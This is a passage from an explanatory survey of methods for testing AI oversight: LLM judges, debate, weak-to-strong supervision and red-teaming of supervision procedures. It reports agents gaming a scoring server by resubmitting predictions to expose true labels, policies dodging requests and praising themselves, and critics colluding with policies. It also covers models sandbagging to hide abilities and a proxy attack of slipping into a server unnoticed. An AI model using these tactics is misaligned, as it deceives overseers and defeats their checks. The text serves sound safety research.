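This happened in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, who used gpt-oss-120b both to teach the small judges and to evaluate the finished policies. The policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies routinely avoided the user's request, invented a justification for doing so, and praised their own response. The researchers had already added rules against manipulative outputs to the judge's instructions.

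The formula also worked on a judge that had no role in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its default judge. On its creative writing section, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the baseline answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models, including OpenAI's o4-mini. A second reference judge is therefore not enough if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

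In such a case, the usual warning signs would be missing. Reward and apparent accuracy would rise, and the training judge would continue to agree with the reference judge, just as would happen if the policy were learning the task.

People spotted the trick easily by reading the outputs, so anyone who relies on a reference judge should also read samples throughout training. But a quick reading wouldn't have been enough in the study by Wen and colleagues, where people who had a few minutes per output were fooled. Having experts review a small random sample slowly would give better evidence. Mixing in tasks with hidden answer keys could also reveal a trick that the policy uses across tasks, but not one it uses only on tasks without keys.

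### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A critic may correctly identify an answer as wrong but be unable to prove it. Kenton and colleagues found a possible example when they trained critics with access to the answer key. The critics learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been hard to persuade or inconsistent, but debate has a more serious problem if the argument itself hides the error.

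An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Imagine a contractor who claims that a building will be finished by June and supports this with estimates for 100 separate tasks. The critic knows that such projects usually run late, but each estimate looks reasonable. If the rules make the critic attack one estimate, it will probably pick a sound one and lose. Nobody can tell where the error is, unlike in the earlier example of counting primes, where an honest debater could always tell which half of the range contained it.

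Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trace the problem to work by Barnes in 2020 and describe a remedy, prover–estimator debate, that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses the smaller claim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken. This repeats until a claim is simple enough to check, and the prover earns reward by showing that the estimator's probabilities were wrong.

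The estimator can give the whole argument a low probability of being right without finding the flaw. If it gives each of the contractor's 100 estimates a 99% chance of being right, and the estimates are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. A contractor who doesn't know where the error is can't easily show that any particular 99% was wrong.

In theory, an honest prover earns a positive reward on average, and a dishonest one earns a negative reward if the estimator's probabilities are accurate. But the theory also requires arguments to be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The contractor's argument is not stable, because raising each estimate's chance of being right to 99.9% raises the chance for the whole project from 37% to 90%. An honest contractor would need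 a more stable argument, such as one based on a schedule with enough spare time to absorb several delays.

Guan and Hou tried to train this kind of debate on questions about long passages. Their main experiment used two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as the prover and estimator, and larger language models judged the final claims. Training penalized the estimator by the squared difference between its probabilities and those verdicts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, while the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models did no better.

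They conclude that the incentives in the theory don't carry over to models trained by reinforcement learning, and that the failure isn't only a matter of scale. The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. With one update every five rounds, the prover had at most 20 updates in a 100-round run, and it barely moved from its starting behaviour, so the results can't show where the incentives would eventually lead. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it could see the passage.

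The study also didn't measure obfuscation. The debates were short, and Guan and Hou didn't plant hidden flaws. They propose first getting coherent arguments and reliable verdicts on the final claims, and testing obfuscation only once the models can learn the game. That test would need long arguments with planted flaws that are much harder to find than to create. It would also need sound arguments of the same length, because otherwise an estimator that distrusted every long argument would get a perfect score.

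## Testing weak-to-strong supervision

Critics and debates are meant to catch a supervisor's mistakes before a policy learns from them. Weak-to-strong supervision leaves those mistakes in the labels, so testers have to test whether the student model learns them.

Tests of weak-to-strong supervision should check whether a strong model that could answer correctly learns to repeat its weak supervisor's mistakes instead. Suppose a weak model sorts insurance claims into honest and fraudulent, and it marks every claim that comes with a police report as honest. A stronger model trained on these labels could learn to identify honest claims, or it could learn to predict the weak model's labels. These two rules give different answers only on fraudulent claims that come with a police report, so only those claims can show which rule the stronger model has learned. On those claims, the training rewards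 it for predicting the weak model's incorrect label.

### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues built their test in three steps:

1. Train a small model on true labels, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the floor.
2. Train a strong model on those weak labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used models related to GPT-4. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing as pretraining the smallest. The models answered 22 sets of two-choice language questions, solved chess puzzles, and predicted which ChatGPT response people would prefer.

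| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the ratings |

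Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the size of the gain varied widely. Even for the language questions, the paper's figures don't match. The figure of about half mentioned earlier comes from the introduction, but in a later section the median for the smallest supervisor and largest student is about 25%. Rewarding the student for confidence raised that median to nearly 80%, because the student could then stick to its own answer when it disagreed with a label. The same change made smaller students perform slightly worse.

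These percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the three-step design.

### How much students copy

One way to detect whether a student copies its supervisor's mistakes is to measure how often the two agree. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a perfect student would agree with it 70% of the time, so agreement above 70% means the student shares some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement after plain training was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

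Students also copied their supervisors more as training went on. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking the true labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small neural networks. With plenty of data, the student first corrected the weak labels, but too much training could then make it worse.

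How well a student model performs depends on the kind of errors in its supervisor's labels as well as their number. Burns and colleagues made sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. Students trained on labels with random errors were much more accurate than the labels themselves, but a student that could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly barely improved on them. In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's label to every question so that the student could simply copy it. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. When they also rewarded the student for confidence, it fell from around 80% to about 5%.

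A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it teaches. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Such a student learns only the errors it can represent. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. They also show that testers can't always tell which supervisor will teach the student best from unlabelled data, however much they have. Testers can sometimes tell if they know exactly how the supervisors learned, but without that knowledge they will usually need some true labels.

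### How human supervision would differ

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two differences from the real problem, and both probably make their results look too good.

Weak models' errors may be harder to imitate than human errors. A model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong, but little practice predicting a small language model's mistakes. The experiment with the added opinions shows how poor the results could be if errors were effortless to copy, though predicting a person's mistake is harder than copying one already written in the text.

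Pretraining data may also contain human answers to the tested tasks. A student trained on thousands of science questions from web forums may need only a little supervision to answer another one. Nobody has written down answers to problems beyond human ability, so a student's knowledge of how to solve them may be harder to draw out.

Burns and colleagues checked for this second problem with image models trained on unlabeled pictures. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. Two students recovered 58% and 42% of the gap, so a student doesn't need to have seen human answers to outperform its supervisor. But the experiment was small and didn't address imitation. To study imitation, the researchers suggest having people, such as third-graders, supervise a strong model on tasks that those people find too hard.

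### Old ability or new knowledge

Weak labels can bring out an ability the student already has, or they can teach it something new. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by sorting test questions by which models got them right. They trained 12 pairs of small open models on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 study.

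On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, students were right 71.9% of the time. They can't have learned those answers from the supervisor, so this is evidence of ability they already had. On questions that the ceiling model got wrong and the supervisor got right, students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. That may overstate the supervisor's contribution, because a second model trained on true labels would probably also get some of these questions right by luck.

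If students can learn from their supervisors, the usual ceiling is too low. The supervisors averaged 79.2%, and the students averaged 75.1% before training and 82.5% after it. The usual ceiling was 86.3%, but a student that combined its own knowledge with its supervisor's could have reached 89.2%. Going by these averages, the students recovered 46% of the gap between the supervisors and the usual ceiling, and 33% of the gap between the supervisors and the higher ceiling.

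Testers also need to measure the student's score before training it on weak labels. A student that already beats its supervisor will show a positive recovery even if it learns nothing from the labels. This could happen with large models, because Burns and colleagues found that their largest models could do many of the language tasks when prompted with five examples.

### Where the remaining errors fall

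A student model can recover most of the performance gap and still be useless for its main purpose. For example, a company might use a weaker model's labels to train a student to approve or reject code changes, then test the student on 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a serious security hole.

| Changes | Supervisor's errors | Student's errors | Ceiling model's errors | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
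| With a security hole (50) | 48 | 45 | 2 | 7% |
| Routine (950) | 152 | 20 | 18 | 99% |
| All (1,000) | 200 | 65 | 20 | 75% |

The student recovers 75% of the gap overall, but it approves 45 of the 50 dangerous changes. The ceiling model, the same model trained on true labels, approves only two, so the student had the ability to recognise dangerous changes. This could easily happen if the supervisor's mistakes on routine changes were scattered, but it approved almost every security hole for the same reason, such as a confident comment in the code. The student would learn that consistent mistake and ignore the scattered ones.

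To catch this, testers should report the student's errors separately for cases where the weak label is wrong. They should also break those results down by how much harm an error would do, because a single figure can be misleading. In this example, the student corrects 143 of the supervisor's 200 mistakes, or about 72%, but it corrects 140 of the 152 mistakes on routine changes and only 3 of the 48 on dangerous ones. Testers should also count the new errors the student makes where the weak label was right. In this example there are eight.

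A random sample may contain too few of the important cases. If a supervisor is right 95% of the time, 1,000 random items will include only about 50 wrong labels, and perhaps two or three of those will be dangerous. Testers may have to search specifically for more of these cases.

Burns and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in chess, even when the labels were correct. Models trained only on easy puzzles improved on the full test set, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before training.

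### Models that make the same mistakes

A student can't correct a supervisor's mistake that it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues found that students gained less on tasks where their own mistakes resembled the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they adjusted for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. They also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

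*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend on a larger scale. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared mistakes more often, but accurate models tended to share them even when they came from different companies.

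Studies of other tasks report similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared mistakes probably explain much of this gap, though weaker models can also outvote a strong one when their mistakes are unrelated.

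A standard formula shows how little extra models add when their errors are correlated. If $N$ estimates have errors of similar size and an average correlation of $r$, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

Three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.2 provide as much as about 2.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 answers provide about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family did not have detectably more similar errors than other models in that study, so picking models from different families may do little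 to reduce the correlation.

Shared mistakes can also distort the scores in a weak-to-strong test. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models scored too high because mistakes they shared with that model were marked correct. Stronger models scored too low because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever that model had made a mistake. A student that copied its supervisor could therefore score too high, and one that had surpassed the reference model would score too low.

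Human supervisors' mistakes may overlap less with the student's own, which would make them easier for the student to correct. But they may also be easier for the student to imitate. Experiments that use only models can't show which effect is larger.

### When agents optimise the score

Anthropic's study of Claude agents shows how much capable researchers can raise a score when they work on it directly. Wen and colleagues gave the agents a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, and asked them to improve the student's predictions of which chat responses people prefer. The agents raised the gap recovered from 0.23 to 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

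The agents never had direct access to the true labels. But they could submit predictions as often as they liked, and a server told them how much of the gap they had recovered. Some agents found ways to raise this number without doing weak-to-strong supervision at all:

- On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer.
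- On programming problems, agents ran the code against tests they had written, or worked out which model had written each solution and how often that model was right.
- Some trained many copies of a student with different random settings, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation.
- Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the true label for that item.

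Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Unlimited scoring can inflate a result even if nobody cheats. If an agent tries 200 equally good methods, and chance variation in each score has a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of the 200 will look about 0.14 better than it really is. This is too small to explain the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. The agents' best method also did well on tasks they hadn't used to develop it, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, though the researchers retuned its settings for those tasks. The second method they tried recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

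The method that produced no significant gain at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, relied on the student already having clear preferences between responses. By Wen and colleagues' measure, the larger model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

A test of a weak-to-strong method needs one set of tasks for development and another that nobody uses to score the method until it is final. The final tasks should come from a different source, because harder questions of the same kind may not expose tricks that exploit a dataset. In the mathematics and programming tests, such tricks also worked on the harder questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside. Someone should also read the method, because an agent can get a high score by running the code instead of using the teacher. If developers plan to use the method on a large model, they also need to test it on one.

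Anthropic adopted some of these precautions in a later study of agents that try to fix faults in other models' behaviour. For each fault, it gave the agents three to five benchmarks from different sources on which to improve the models' scores, and held back others. It also measured whether the fixes damaged the models' general abilities. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the accepted fixes may still have harmed abilities that nobody measured, and that the researchers didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

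## Red-teaming the supervision itself

Without being asked to look, the Claude agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study found flaws in a scoring system that its designers had missed. Testers can also search for such flaws deliberately, by having a red team play the attacker and seeing how bad a model it can build before the supervision procedure detects a problem.

In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposed testing supervision by looking for models that make it fail. The red team trains a version of the company's own model to do harmful things that the supervision procedure approves, and testers confirm the harm by some other means. Most red-teaming instead looks for inputs that make a model fail, such as a question that gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions.

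The test is meant to establish local adequacy, the ability to recognise harmful actions by one model in one setting. Greenblatt and Shlegeris count only actions that the model knows would be harmful, which excludes honest mistakes. For example, if a model approves a bridge without knowing that the steel is defective, a supervisor who agrees has missed a fault, but the model hasn't deceived them.

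Testers usually can't check for the failure they fear most, so the red team aims for a proxy failure that they can check. Suppose a model writes code for a data centre, and the company worries that the model could hide a security hole, use the hole to get into a server and then do something nobody notices. The red team's model instead has to get into the same server and delete a particular file, because testers can easily check whether the file is gone.

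### How this differs from sandwiching

A good score in a sandwiching experiment may mean that the procedure can catch bad work. But a procedure that misses bad work could also score well if the model never produced any.

One advantage of sandwiching is that it can detect the benefit of methods that make the model more inclined to be helpful and honest without strengthening supervision. An adversarial test misses this benefit because the red team trains the good behaviour away. Greenblatt and Shlegeris recommend using both tests, and allowing for the possibility that a misaligned model would behave well during sandwiching to make the supervision look better than it is.

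### The trade-off curve

A simple way to train the red team's model is to reward it for approval and for bad work at the same time:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{oversight}} - (1-\alpha) R_{\text{true}}$$

Here $R_{\text{oversight}}$ is the reward from the supervision procedure, $R_{\text{true}}$ is the reward from a more reliable source such as experts, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The reward in this formula favours wrong answers, whereas Kenton and colleagues told a proposer to answer wrongly but used a reward that still favoured right ones.

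When $\alpha$ is 1, the second term disappears and the model gets ordinary training, as in sandwiching. As $\alpha$ falls, the model is trained to give up more approval for the same drop in its true score. Losing one point of approval benefits the model if its true score drops by more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ points, which is 4 points when $\alpha$ is 0.8, 1 point when it is 0.5 and a quarter of a point when it is 0.2.

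Suppose an AI writes safety reports on chemical plants, and a company is choosing between two ways of reviewing them. Engineers who reinspect the plants supply the true scores. The red team trains four models against each procedure, with these invented results out of 100:

| $\alpha$ | Procedure A: approval | Procedure A: true score | Procedure B: approval | Procedure B: true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
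| 1 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 79 | 70 | 79 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 58 | 75 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 45 | 38 | 60 | 20 |

A sandwiching experiment would produce only the top row, where the procedures are equal. To use the other rows, the company needs to know how much approval varies between ordinary training runs. If approval usually falls between 78 and 82, a policy with an approval score of 79 won't arouse suspicion. The worst policy in that range has a true score of 70 under procedure A and 40 under procedure B. Procedure B therefore can't rule out a policy whose reports are little more than half as good as they should be.

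On a graph with approval on the horizontal axis and true score on the vertical axis, procedure A's curve slopes down to the left because the work can't get much worse without losing approval. Procedure B's curve drops almost vertically from the ordinary policy, so the work can get much worse with little loss of approval. If one procedure's curve is better everywhere, that procedure is better. If the curves cross, they should be compared over the range of approval that ordinary training reaches.

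A similar contrast appears in experiments on monitors that flag cheating while a policy trains. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares realistic monitors with simulated ones, which started with the correct verdicts and had some flipped at random to reduce their accuracy. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as realistic monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

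This is probably because a policy can learn which kinds of cheating a real monitor misses, but can't learn to predict random errors. With the 90% monitor, the researchers calculate that cheating earned an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. The experiment shows that a monitor's accuracy is a poor guide to its robustness, but it doesn't show how bad an approved policy could be, because these policies were only pursuing ordinary reward.

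*Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2026) measured a trade-off curve for a weak model that grades research plans. A strong model could write plans that the weak grader rated near the top but a better-informed grader rated below those of a much weaker model. The researchers needed the better-informed grader to find instructions that closed the gap.

### Codenames with flawed judges

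Other researchers tried adversarial rewards on a simplified version of Codenames, a party game in which a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to some words and away from others. Each game had six good words and four bad ones. The partner was a fixed program that guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad one. The true score was the number of good words the partner guessed. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model learned to give the clues.

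The judges were also programs, with deliberate flaws. A negligent judge ignored two of the four bad words. A biased judge considered all four but underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue. A lazy judge skipped two of the good words, so it tended to score clues too low.

The model trained under three procedures. In the simplest one, the judge predicted the score from the clue alone. In consultancy, the model also listed the words its clue was meant to suggest, and the judge decided whether the partner would guess them all. In the critique version, a second model named a bad word and claimed the partner would guess it before one of the listed words, and the judge only had to check that claim.

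The table gives average scores over 4,096 games, first after ordinary training and then after training with a strong incentive to mislead the judge. The judge's scores use different scales in different procedures, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Procedure | Judge's flaw | True score, ordinary | True score, adversarial | Judge's score, ordinary | Judge's score, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
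| Judge alone | None | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Judge alone | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Judge alone | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 | 4.26 | 3.94 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | 2.10 | 2.04 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| Critiques | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | 1.90 | 2.12 |

With a negligent judge and ordinary training, the judge alone produced a slightly better model than consultancy (2.78 against 2.70). A sandwiching test would have shown little difference between the two. The adversarial incentive cut the true score by 38% with the judge alone and by 13% with consultancy. The unaided judge's own score fell by only 5%, so it would hardly have revealed the drop.

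Critiques protected the negligent judge because it no longer had to look through the bad words. They didn't protect the biased judge, which still had to compare words and still compared them wrongly. In that case, the judge's score rose while the true score fell, though the researchers suspect that chance played a part.

The researchers changed the reward formula so that the incentive had no effect whenever the flawed judge agreed with a flawless one. An earlier version without this property had harmed training even when the judge was sound. The simple formula has a related problem when a procedure is perfect, because $R_{\text{oversight}}$ then equals $R_{\text{true}}$ and the reward becomes $(2\alpha - 1)R_{\text{true}}$. When $\alpha$ is 0.6, the reward is a fifth of its normal size, so the model may learn poorly for reasons unrelated to deception.

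The experiment shows that the measurement works, but it is weak evidence of how well critiques would help a negligent person. The researchers designed each procedure to cover particular flaws, and the code guaranteed this coverage. They also gave only the clue-writing model, not the critic, a reason to mislead.

### What a failed attack proves

If a red team succeeds, testers have an example of a policy that supervision wrongly approves. If it fails, they would like to conclude that the supervision is locally adequate. That conclusion needs three premises:

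1. Getting away with the proxy failure is no harder than getting away with the real one.
2. The red team has drawn out the model's full ability to mislead the procedure.
3. The test covers the setting in which the company will use the model.

If any of these is false, the red team can fail even though the real model would succeed.

### Whether the proxy resembles the real failure

Greenblatt and Shlegeris want a proxy that includes most of what makes the real failure difficult. In the data centre, both the proxy and the real attack require getting into the server unnoticed, and a model that can do that can easily delete a file.

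But a visible ending can make the proxy harder for the red team. If deleting the file triggers an alert, the supervisor may catch the red team's model when it would have missed one that acted less visibly. Testers can avoid this by not giving the supervisor access to the check on the file.

The problem is worse when the real failure has no decisive step. A model might give a research group slightly bad advice for a year without needing to break into anything, so there would be no single act for a proxy to copy. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that their method works better for flagrantly harmful actions than for answers that are less helpful than they could have been.

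To test how well people supervise a model's advice, they suggest moving to a field where testers know more than the supervisors. For example, mathematicians might need to supervise a model's work in a new subfield. Testers could choose an established subfield instead and recruit judges who know about as much about it as the mathematicians know about the new one. Specialists in the established subfield can then tell when the model's advice is deliberately bad. The match won't be exact, because the model has probably read far more about the established subfield, which could make it more or less convincing.

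Testers also have to think of the ways a model might deceive them before they can build a proxy for each. Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that a deception is easier to think of than to carry out, so people could anticipate the strategies of models somewhat smarter than themselves. They expect this to stop being true at some point.

### Two approved answers that contradict each other

Greenblatt and Shlegeris also describe a check that needs no answer key. The red team trains two copies of a model to win reviewers' approval independently, and rewards them for contradicting each other. Suppose one copy persuades its reviewers that a dam is safe, and the other persuades an equally qualified group that the dam is about to fail. The testers then know that at least one approved answer is badly wrong, even if they can't tell which.

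The contradiction has to be real. Two very different research plans may both be good, so a procedure that approves both isn't necessarily wrong.

Even if the red team can't produce such a pair, the procedure may still be inadequate, because it could be forcing every model towards the same wrong answer. For example, reviewers who all learned from a textbook with an error would approve the false answer and reject the correct one, so the two copies could never win approval for opposite answers. The check therefore has to be combined with tests on questions with known answers.

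### Whether the red team tried hard enough

An attack can fail because the supervision is strong or because the attack is weak. The Codenames experiment has an example of this ambiguity, because the researchers also tried a search program in place of the language model. The program drew clues at random and kept the one with the highest reward. These are the true scores with the negligent judge:

| Procedure | Language model, ordinary | Language model, adversarial | Search, ordinary | Search, adversarial |
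|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 2.78 | 1.73 | 2.16 | 1.12 |
| Consultancy | 2.70 | 2.35 | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Critiques | 2.95 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.07 |

Consultancy looked much more robust than the judge alone when the attacker was the language model, but it was no better against the search. The researchers think the search may have exploited noise in the program that measures how similar words are. Even if so, the weakness was in the procedure, and the language model had mostly failed to find it. Only critique was robust against both attackers. Testers can check a red team by planting a known weakness in the procedure, as these researchers did, and seeing whether the team finds it.

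Work on prover–verifier games, in which one model tries to convince another that an answer is right, offers some ways to strengthen an attack. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) warns against relying on the verifier's accuracy during training, because a verifier can score well by recognising a superficial habit in the prover's false messages without checking the argument. The researchers therefore stopped training the verifier and gave the prover many more attempts, both by continuing to train the prover and, separately, by optimising its messages directly.

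A red team can also report how much work an attack took, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained a "sneaky" prover to write convincing but wrong solutions and counted the training steps it needed to find them. The number rose over successive rounds of training, so the verifier had become harder to fool. An attacker with more compute might still succeed, and the paper says that a fuller evaluation would use several kinds of attack.

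*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the adversary the correct answer. The adversary doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid, so it only has to make a wrong answer convincing.

### Whether the model holds back

All of this assumes the model cooperates with the red team. A misaligned model might sandbag by not exploiting a weakness during the test, so that it can use the weakness later.

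Greenblatt and Shlegeris take this objection seriously but don't think it defeats the approach. The red team rewards the model for getting past supervision, so a model that holds back gets less reward, and training should push it to do better. They expect this to work in most important settings, except when a behaviour is so rare that the model never shows it in training and so can't be rewarded for it. They add that testers sometimes need only an estimate of how well a model would do if it tried, which they might get by extrapolating from smaller models.

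Experiments on debate suggest that training can be slow to restore an ability that a model is withholding. In 2026 Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to accept another model's lies about health while remaining a capable critic on other subjects. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly by itself. The trained model caught 8% of the health lies, compared with 56% for the original model.

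The researchers then rewarded the critic for correct verdicts, using simulated judges that penalised it for between 10% and 100% of the health lies it accepted. With a perfect judge, the critic had recovered to 74% after 6,380 training steps and was still improving. A critic that had never learned to hold back levelled off near 90% long before then. Weaker judges widened the gap between the two critics. Language-model judges did slightly worse than simulated judges with the same catch rate, perhaps because they kept missing the same lies.

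A red team with held-out ground truth is closer to the perfect judge than to the weak ones, so it has the best chance of restoring the ability. But at 74% and still rising, the ability was not fully restored, so a red team that stopped there would have underestimated the model.

In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions wrongly on every subject. They then trained it through debates against itself, with instructions to keep underperforming only on health questions. Its accuracy on other subjects rose back towards its original level, but its accuracy on health recovered much more slowly, and longer debates slowed that recovery further.

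The judges tended to penalise the debaters for trying to underperform, so the model wasn't fooling them. Accuracy on health questions recovered more slowly because improvement on other subjects stopped carrying over to health, and only about 14% of the training questions were about health. Raising that share to half made both groups of questions recover at the same rate. Without the instruction to underperform, the share made no difference. Testers who reported only average accuracy would have concluded that the model was recovering well.

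These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had deliberately made them underperform. The results are still a reason not to assume that a few rounds of training will reveal everything a model can do.

### Whether the test covers the setting of use

Local adequacy applies to one model in one setting, so a company has to repeat the test for each combination of model and setting. A procedure that catches sabotage in code may not help with bad writing advice, where the possible failures and remedies are different.

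One commenter objected that the proposal must rely at some level on an analogy between weak models and strong ones. Shlegeris replied that it doesn't, because testers evaluate the model they intend to use, in every setting where they intend to use it. This is the main attraction of the approach, since testers who evaluate a 2026 model directly don't have to infer anything about it from a 2024 model's results.

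The drawback is that any change to the setting can make the result out of date. If a company gives its coding model access to a new tool, or cuts the time reviewers spend on each code change from ten minutes to five, it has a new setting. A general-purpose assistant works in thousands of settings, many of which its developers haven't thought of. The company could group similar settings and test a few from each group, but it would then be extrapolating again, though only to similar settings.

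The test must also cover everything that contributes to the verdict, including the people. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a model is more likely to exploit a flawed helper system if the helper supplies the model's training signal. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think this matters less for a reward model. They accept that a reward model is hard to make robust, but argue that developers can keep updating it with fresh verdicts, which should stop a policy from exploiting any one flaw for long. In their view, the full procedure that produces the fresh verdicts is what has to withstand attack.

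However, fresh verdicts help only if they are right. When reviewers can't understand the output, they may approve the same exploit every time they see it, and the updated reward model will learn to approve it too. A red team that attacks only the reward model could therefore miss a weakness in the reviewers.

### When the supervised model helps to supervise

In debate and assisted feedback, the critic may be a copy of the model under supervision. If it is, the red team has to ask whether the two could cooperate.

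Suppose a policy earns 80 points for writing an ordinary program, and its critic earns 60 for the bugs it reports. The red team then builds a policy that inserts one kind of security hole and a critic that reports every kind of bug except that one. If the policy still earns 80 and the critic earns 59, training would hardly discourage this behavior, so the supervision is inadequate. If the critic's score drops to 40 because other checks keep finding the holes it ignored, training would push it to report them.

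Greenblatt and Shlegeris would therefore test the whole system at once. The red team has to present a set of policies that all earn about as much reward as usual, while the procedure fails to penalise some proxy failure. Every formal definition of this that Greenblatt and Shlegeris tried had a counterexample, though the counterexamples seemed unrealistic to them. They suggest that testers might use common sense to decide whether a red team has found a real problem.

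Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) partly addresses the risk that an AI judge colludes with the policy. To let a harmful behaviour through, the judge has to stay silent almost every time it appears. If a judge overlooks half of the cases, the other half will probably be enough to train the behaviour away or to reveal that the policy is misaligned. Such a judge would miss all of ten independent cases about once in a thousand times. Testers can therefore construct examples of the behaviour and check that the judge flags them.

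This test works only if the judge can't tell the constructed examples from real ones, because otherwise a colluding judge could flag every planted failure and ignore the real ones. The DeepMind document suggests making the examples by changing real data only slightly. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's red-team model, by contrast, can know that it is part of a test, because it is rewarded for beating the supervision.

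## Testing whether supervisors detect concealed dangerous capabilities

A red team that underestimates its own model may conclude that a weak supervision procedure is sound. Developers face a similar risk when they test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. They use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs, so if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms to hide an ability, they may release it with too few safeguards.

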